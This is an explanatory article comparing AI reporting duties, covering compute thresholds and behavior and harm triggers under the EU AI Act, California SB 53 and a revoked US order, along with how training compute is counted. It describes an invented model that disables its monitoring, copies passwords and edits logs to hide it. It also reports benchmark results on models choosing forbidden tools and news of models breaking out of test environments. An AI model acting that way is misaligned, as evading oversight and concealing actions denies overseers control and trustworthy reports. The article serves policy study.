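# Notification when an AI model crosses a compute or capability threshold, compared with reporting of harm or misbehavior

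## What are threshold, behavior and harm triggers?

Laws in the European Union (EU) and California require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to report certain information about them to public authorities. Each duty to report has a trigger, the event or fact that makes it apply. A *threshold trigger* applies when a model passes a set level of training compute (roughly, the amount of calculation used to train it) or capability (what it can do), whatever the model has done. A *behavior trigger* applies when someone observes a model acting in a specified way, such as deceiving its developer, whether or not it causes harm. A *harm trigger* applies when death, injury, damage or another listed harm has occurred.

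A threshold trigger can alert a regulator to a model before the developer has finished building it. At that point, the regulator learns little more than that a large model is coming, because no one yet knows how it will behave. A harm trigger gives the regulator much more definite information, but only after people have been hurt. Much of the disagreement over which trigger to rely on is about how to weigh earlier notice against better information.

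Most official definitions of an AI incident are based on harm that has already happened, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" in *Article 3* (European Commission text) as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm.

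Behavior triggers are rarer. The clearest example is a clause in California's law for developers of the largest models, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025). It covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared the law with the AI Act in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and concluded that only this clause works as a trigger without confirmed harm.

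Older industries are less likely to wait for damage before requiring a report. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reports of many precursors to large-scale harm, even when the event came nowhere near causing it. US transport investigators require reports of some malfunctions that hurt nobody, and World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want a similar rule for AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The last condition is easy to meet, because a developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon and never learn what the person did next.

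### Why lawmakers count compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore about what 53,000 such chips would perform in a week at that speed, and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high.

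Lawmakers are worried about capability, and they use compute as a proxy for it. *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities" and calls cumulative compute "one of the relevant approximations" for them. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is subject to extra duties if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The EU's legal threshold is therefore one of capability, and the compute threshold is a practical way to find out which models have crossed it.

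Developers can test a model's capability only after building it, but they can estimate its training compute beforehand from the training plan. The company that supplies the chips can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks capability well enough to be useful. Heim and Koessler point to scaling laws, the regular relations researchers have found between training compute and a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. Because compute is expensive, a high enough threshold exempts small firms.

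Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it as an initial filter, followed by closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on compute, capability and risk. Compute is the easiest to measure but the poorest guide to risk, while capability is a better guide but harder to measure. The ideal would be a limit on risk itself, like the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for such a limit.

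### Two jobs for a threshold

Crossing a compute threshold can be an event that a developer must report. In the EU, for example, under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must give notice within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. A compute threshold can also determine which developers must report *other* events. In California, a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents. The law does not require it to report crossing the threshold.

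The EU threshold both triggers notification and determines which providers must report serious incidents. The distinction matters because a badly placed threshold has different consequences for each. If a dangerous model falls just below a threshold that triggers notification, the regulator misses one notice. But if the threshold determines who must report, the developer would have no duty under that law to tell anyone, even if the model deceived it or caused a death.

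### One model from plan to accident

Consider an invented model called Osier.

Osier's developer begins by reserving 100,000 A100 chips for sixteen weeks, enough for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold trigger based on expected compute can already apply, even though Osier does not exist yet. *Recital 112* of the AI Act explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

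If the chips ran at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach, Osier would pass 10^25 FLOP on the fourth day of training and 10^26 in the sixth week. A threshold trigger that requires an actual crossing would apply on those dates. Behavior and harm triggers would not apply yet because there is no behavior or harm to report.

Then the developer tests the finished model and finds that Osier can break into a well-defended company network without help. A capability threshold set at that level would apply now, months after the compute threshold. In another test, the staff deliberately give Osier a chance to switch off the software that monitors it, and Osier does so. Whether a behavior trigger applies depends on its wording. California's clause excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. Such an exclusion saves developers from reporting every test that elicits deception,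 but it omits what may be the earliest sign of trouble.

Before release, the developer's own engineers use Osier to write code. It copies passwords it doesn't need and edits the logs to hide this. An engineer notices three weeks later. A behavior trigger applies even though nobody has been harmed, but the conduct would have gone unreported if the engineer had not looked.

Release does not by itself activate any of the three triggers. Customers start to use Osier, but its compute, capabilities and behavior do not change.

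Four months later, an electricity company is using Osier to schedule work on its network. Osier cuts power to the wrong district, and two people on home ventilators die. The deaths meet a harm trigger. Investigators trace the error to an out-of-date map supplied by the company and find that it is unrelated to the passwords or the logs. The regulator should hear about the accident, but it provides no evidence about whether Osier was working against its developer.

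### Misalignment, capability and propensity

The conduct with the passwords suggests *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims or tends to act in ways that its developers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from a loss of control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but developers might also keep a misaligned one under control with enough safety measures. It is disputed whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable system.

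Misalignment concerns a model's *propensity*, or what it tends to do, as distinct from its capability, or what it is able to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviors it may show while completing them. A model can have one without the other. For example, it may be able to design a cyberattack but reliably decline to, or it may be inclined to sabotage its developer but lack the ability.

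*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It gave models simulated dangerous tools, so that a lack of skill could not hold them back. Each task came with a safe tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result. The safe tool always returned an error, and increasingly urgent messages pressed the model to finish. Under that pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of choosing the forbidden tool. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its description and the warnings stayed the same. General capability was largely unrelated to safe behavior. The test was designed to tempt 2025 models and gave them no working safe tool, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. But they show that a model can choose a harmful action that it could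 not have carried out unaided.

*VirtualCrime* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulated crimes. The two models carried out each step almost equally well but differed widely in how inclined they were to do harm, a difference that a capability test would not have shown.

There is also a mathematical reason why propensity fits awkwardly with thresholds. In the standard model of test results, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the one tells against the other, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps, so "above this level" is a sensible place to draw a line. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves, one rising and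 one falling:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

Plotted against θ, the strength of the tendency, the probability of success forms a hill, with success likely only between the two limits. For example, a model might choose between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars, which pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average. A model that is too cautious takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both earn less on average than the second option pays. Across six families of models, ability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. The propensities tested were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the distinction between ability and propensity more than it supports any particular way of measuring deceit.

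The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to be present for AI systems to escape human control: the capability to undermine that control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. A threshold trigger relates to capability, and a behavior trigger relates to propensity when someone is watching. A harm trigger may mean that all three conditions were present, or that something ordinary went wrong, such as an out-of-date map.

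### Five tests for a trigger

The triggers differ in how many cases they miss, how often they raise false alarms, how much lead time they give, whether outsiders can check them, and how easily developers can avoid them.

A missed case is a model or event that should have been reported to the regulator but was not. Threshold triggers miss dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Behavior triggers miss misbehavior that nobody notices, and automated monitoring leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the failures. Harm triggers can miss harm that builds up across many smaller incidents. For example, users of the Grok chatbot produced sexual or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. On the severity scale that Gomez and colleagues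 used, each image might have rated as moderate harm, and only the total as severe.

Whether a notice is a false alarm depends on its purpose. Suppose ten models cross a compute threshold and one of them is misaligned. Nine of the ten notices are false alarms if they are meant to warn of misalignment, but there may be none if they are meant to identify models worth examining.

Lead time is the interval between the trigger and the harm that the authorities hope to prevent. In Osier's case, the threshold gave most of a year, the edited logs gave several months, and the blackout gave none, though a report of one accident can still help prevent the next. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the time before release matters most. *Recital 112* notes that compliance measures may be harder to implement after release.

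Under California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA, the state's Department of Technology reviews who the law should cover and considers how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple that decision is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Chip suppliers can help confirm a compute figure. Deaths and blackouts are public, though AI's role in them may not be. Evidence of misbehavior inside a company is usually in that company's own logs, and questioning the model can't replace them. In *VirtualCrime*, both Claude models refused at high rates when interrogated after the simulation, although they had behaved very differently during it.

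A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training with less compute. This generally produces a less capable model, as Heim and Koessler argue, and so removes some of the danger. A developer can also avoid a behavior trigger by keeping fewer logs, but this only makes misbehavior less likely to be discovered, without changing the model.

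## What do the notification duties in the EU and the United States require?

The EU requires the developer of a very large model to notify the European Commission, often before training begins. The United States had a comparable duty from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it. The American duty required developers to report more information and applied even to models that no one planned to sell. The European duty rests on legislation, which is harder to undo than a president's order. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the duty.

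### Which models the EU duty covers

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act apply to *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The duty to notify falls on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops such a model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company based outside the EU is also a provider if it offers the model there.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. As a rough test, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather is outside the category even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. By the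 same reasoning, a very large model that could only design proteins would probably be outside it too, even if those proteins were dangerous.

The Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (*systemic-risk models* for short). A model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the standard rises as those models improve. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, as Article 51 allows. *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a Commission web page for providers, lists the threshold as "currently under review".

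The text of Article 52 requires notice of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, only compute triggers a notice until a delegated act adds other measures, with a related compute test for companies that modify someone else's model. If a provider matched the leading models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would arguably be a systemic-risk model with all the extra duties, but the provider would not have to send a notice, and the Commission would need to learn about the model in some other way.

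### When notice is due and what it contains

The European Commission's text of Article 52 gives providers two weeks to send a notice, and that period can begin before training does. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider must track the model's actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists, because later training could take the total over the threshold.

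Osier's developer planned to use about thirty times the EU threshold, so it could notify the Commission before training began. If it finished its estimate the night before training and then took the full two weeks allowed, the notice would arrive about ten days after Osier passed 10^25, but still more than three months before training ended.

The notice can be very short, but it must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, the guidelines specifically list the estimated compute, in FLOP to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Osier's developer might report 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and explain that it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run.

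Neither item concerns what the model can do or how it behaves. The provider does not have to describe its plans for safety testing, the safeguards it intends to use, or who will have access to the model. Some of these omissions are unavoidable before training, but Article 52 does not require the provider to add to the notice later, when there is conduct to report. If tests in the fifth month show that Osier will switch off its own monitoring, the compute figure is still correct and the notice is still complete.

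Further training by the same provider does not require a new notice either. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run, and it treats everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. This approach suits compute, because the total only grows, but it suits conduct less well, because developers shape much of a model's behavior in the later rounds of training. Two versions of Osier could behave very differently and still fall under one notice. The provider has a separate duty to reassess the risks throughout the model's life, but that duty does not by itself require it to notify the Commission.

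### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider whose model has crossed the threshold may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider must supply the evidence.

The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission would look at the model's actual or predicted test scores and at how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with outdated methods, and forecasts that it will score far below the leaders, would therefore have a reasonable case. The argument also gets easier to make over time, since the leading models improve while the threshold stays the same. It would be much harder for Osier's developer to make, because Osier is at thirty times the threshold.

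The guidelines strongly advise a provider that contests the classification to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, training methods, expected use of tools and other features that affect its capabilities. The Commission therefore learns far more about a model when its provider contests the classification than when the provider accepts it, and all the additional information is about capability.

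A provider can also argue that its model, despite having high-impact capabilities, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Osier's developer therefore could not avoid the extra duties by showing that it had trained Osier to refuse dangerous requests.

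That rule is sensible because safeguards can fail and people can remove them. It also means that the classification depends very little on propensity. A model can be put in the class without any evidence that it behaves badly, and showing that it behaves well will not normally take it out.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been wrong or seriously incomplete.

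### Designation by the Commission

If a provider does not report that its model has crossed the compute threshold, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model when it finds out. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify.

The European Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The duties then begin only when the provider learns of the decision. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business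 users in the EU have access to it.

The criterion on capability tests also covers a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission writes in its FAQ on the Act that these can be decisive for the models inside AI agents, systems that act on their environment, for example by operating other software. Autonomy is probably the criterion most relevant to misalignment, since a misaligned model can do more damage if it works for hours without supervision. But autonomy is still a capability, and Annex XIII does not mention deception or resistance to human control.

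A model's conduct could start the designation process through the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. An escape from a test environment might well raise that suspicion. The Commission would still have to justify the designation under the criteria in Annex XIII, and the misconduct alone might not meet them.

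The Commission had planned to depend on these alerts early on. The duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel to monitor models in the meantime. But the Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

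The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*, members discussed incidents in which people lost control of models, developments in how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The page does not mention any qualified alert.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can use the list to see which models carry the extra duties, but Article 52 does not require the list to include anything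 about how those models behave.

### The duties that follow

Because the notice contains so little, much of its value depends on what the provider must do next. The European Commission's questions and answers for providers summarize the four duties that Article 55 sets for providers of systemic-risk models. Providers must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing the model. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against theft and other attacks.

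These duties require attention to a model's conduct. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that these providers must address, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A provider can hardly assess the risk of losing control of a model without examining how the model tends to behave when given the opportunity.

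However, Article 55 requires the provider to report only serious incidents to the AI Office, so the provider does not have to send most of its findings to anyone. The AI Office has to ask for a model's technical documentation if it wants to see it. Providers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, also agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release and to consider the model's propensities as a possible source of those risks. The Commission might receive Osier's compute figure before training and the first account of its behavior many months later, shortly before customers began to use it.

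A provider that does not sign the Code must show that it complies by some other adequate means, which the Commission will assess.

### Models in testing and models kept in-house

It is unclear whether the extra duties would have applied to Osier when it copied the passwords and edited the logs, because only its developer's own engineers were using it then. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, makes an exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their providers place them on the market. Read literally, this exception means that a model in training is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so it cannot be a systemic-risk model and no one has to notify the Commission about it. Article 2(8) supports this reading, because it excludes research, testing and development before market release from the whole Act.

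The Commission's guidelines assume the opposite. They quote the exception without explaining how it fits with a notice that may be due before training starts, or with a duty to assess risks from the start of the main training run. One way to reconcile the exception with these duties is to consider what the provider intends. The Commission tells providers to notify the AI Office about systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". On this view, a company that trains a model to sell it in the EU is already preparing to be a provider, and the notice is part of that preparation.

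The wording of Article 52 gives this view some support. The article requires notice when it "becomes known" that a model *will* meet the condition, and Recital 112 explains that providers can know this before training ends. Those words would have little purpose if no duty could apply until release. However, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the definition in Article 3 does not mention the provider's intentions. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

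This objection probably matters less for the notice than for the duties in Article 55. A company that plans to sell a model loses little by reporting a compute figure early, since it would have to report the figure at release anyway. But if the exception covers testing, the company would have no duty under the Act to assess or contain the model's risks during the months when its staff first see how the model behaves.

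According to the European Commission, a provider can place a model on the market without giving outsiders access to it, if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Osier's developer never released the model but relied on it to run a service for European customers, the Act would probably apply. If the developer used Osier only to design the next model, the Act probably would not apply. Many cases fall between these two and are harder to judge. For example, engineers might use Osier to write some of the code for a commercial product when they could have written that code without it, and the Commission's guidelines do not explain how much help makes a process essential.

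This matters for misalignment because a misaligned model could most easily interfere with its developer's work from inside the company's own systems, for example by weakening the company's monitoring or tampering with the training of its successor. A model used only for internal research could do both, and the Commission might never have received even a compute figure for it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

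The Commission could not impose fines for breaches of these duties during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for its own tests, require providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

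Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Such a request can lead to a formal investigation but does not open one.

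By then two companies had disclosed serious misbehavior by their models. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first round of requests to leading developers, the Commission asked whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

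Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing.

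In this case, even a timely, accurate notice about either company's model would have given the Commission a compute figure but no hint of a break-in. The classification gives the Commission a reason to ask a company how it contains its models, and penalties if the company fails to answer. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, the Commission can still ask, but it may be unable to punish poor containment before release.

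Little is public about the notices themselves. The European Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement does not mention any notification, rebuttal or designation, and the Commission's pages on the duties for general-purpose models do not give the number of notices received. The Commission may have received notices without disclosing them, since they can contain trade secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether providers notify on time, how often they contest the classification, or whether the Commission has ever used its power to designate a model that is below the threshold.

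The Commission has some ways to find models that no one has reported. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers and another for companies that build products on providers' models, and either could reveal a model that has crossed the threshold. The office's staff is small for the task. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

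### The American duty of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, *dual-use foundation models*, which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such threats were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and a model's evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation, which is a form of misalignment.

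Until the Commerce Department could write a more precise definition, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the compute threshold was 10^23. These specialized models are much smaller than chatbots, but some might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The EU duty has no equivalent threshold, since a model that can work only with biological sequences would probably not count as general-purpose.

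Companies also had to report computing clusters, meaning groups of connected machines in one data center, with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. This gave the government a second way to learn of a large training run, since a company needs the machines before it can train the model.

Companies had to report much more than a compute figure. They had to describe their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft and interference. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Until official guidance on testing was ready, these results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model could copy itself or spread. These requirements applied whether or not a company planned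 to release the model. Because the order applied to training itself, there was little doubt that it covered models in development, a point that is unclear under the EU duty.

The government required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used this authority to make developers report their safety test results and other information to the Commerce Department. The government did not publish the reports.

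In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the collection regular in a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about training, security and red-team results, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau knew of no more than fifteen companies that exceeded the thresholds.

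Quarterly reporting could have been slower than the EU's two-week deadline. A company that changed its plans just after one quarterly deadline might have waited almost three months to report the change, though the requirement to report plans six months ahead would have made up for much of the delay. The follow-up questions were the more important difference. They would have recurred for as long as a company kept training large models, and the answers could have included any red-team findings about a model's conduct.

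The bureau never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Neither the revocation nor the new order created another reporting duty, and no federal requirement to report a training run, or a model above a compute threshold, appears to have replaced the old one.

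The remaining duties in the United States come from the states. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but it does not require them to report when a model crosses a threshold. These summaries cover some models that the EU's rules on market placement may leave out, though developers do the assessments themselves.

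South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Companies responsible for systems above it must assess and reduce the risks and submit the results to the science ministry.

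## How is training compute counted and checked?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they run. Each estimate takes a single multiplication and can be made before training starts. It is harder for a regulator to check the result from outside. The regulator can readily confirm that a very large run is above the EU threshold, but relies mostly on what the developer reports when a run is close to it.

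### Counting from the model and its data

A language model consists of *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four. Together they give the usual formula:

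training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model, smaller than Osier, has 400 billion active parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Each token requires 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so the full run requires 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model passes the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 28% of the way through training, and stays below California's threshold of 10^26.

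The formula uses active parameters because many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) builds on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an openly available model. The name means that it has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Putting 397 billion into the formula would overstate the model's compute by a factor of about 23.

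The formula also leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text but usually makes little difference to the total. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the simple formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

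### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no information about the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

*Utilization* is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. In language-model training it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Osier's total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP was calculated at full speed. At 40% utilization, the same chips would perform only 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same sixteen weeks.

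Suppose the developer of the smaller model uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilization, the chips perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Training passes 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days and finishes after 52 days, with the same total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the estimate should use the peak speed for the number format used in training. A developer that used the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would typically overestimate its compute by a factor of two.

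Real estimates rarely match as closely as in this example. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a wide spread. Earlier research they cite found that the methods differ by a factor of two at most, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one estimate were 1.4 times the other, the mean would be within about 20% of each. The Commission did not adopt this proposal and lets developers choose any method.

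### Why the developer knows before training starts

Before training begins, the developer of the invented model must decide how many parameters the model will have, collect 15 trillion tokens and reserve 20,000 chips for almost two months. By then it knows every number the formulas need except utilization, which it can estimate well from small-scale trials. The planned total is 3.6 times the threshold, so the model would still cross it even if the developer's estimate were twice the true figure. Equipment failures are unlikely to change this. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, which reduced utilization by an estimated 1%.

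Erben and colleagues describe a typical schedule for preparing a training run, though they had to infer much of it because companies keep their processes private. Developers plan their infrastructure three to twelve months before training, design the model one to three months before, and run scaling experiments two to six weeks before. They commit chips to the run in the final two weeks. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at that point, when the compute estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of it.

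If the developer finished its estimate on the day training began, the EU's two-week deadline would fall on day 14, about half a day before the model passed 10^25. The notice might then be unnecessary, for example if the developer abandoned the run in its second week.

When a developer trains a model in many small steps, it is harder to say when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. For example, a model might finish its main run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then receive further training every month, with no single decision taking it over the threshold. For such cases, the study suggests requiring notice when the developer commits to a training plan that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

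### What the Commission counts

To use either formula, the developer has to know which work to include. The general rule, set out in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. However, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. The annex also gives examples, which the Commission may change as technology develops.

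| Compute used for | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in the main run or afterward | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights become part of the new model | Yes |
| Training a parent model from which the new model learns by distillation | No |
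| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research or failed experiments that contribute only lessons for the staff | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

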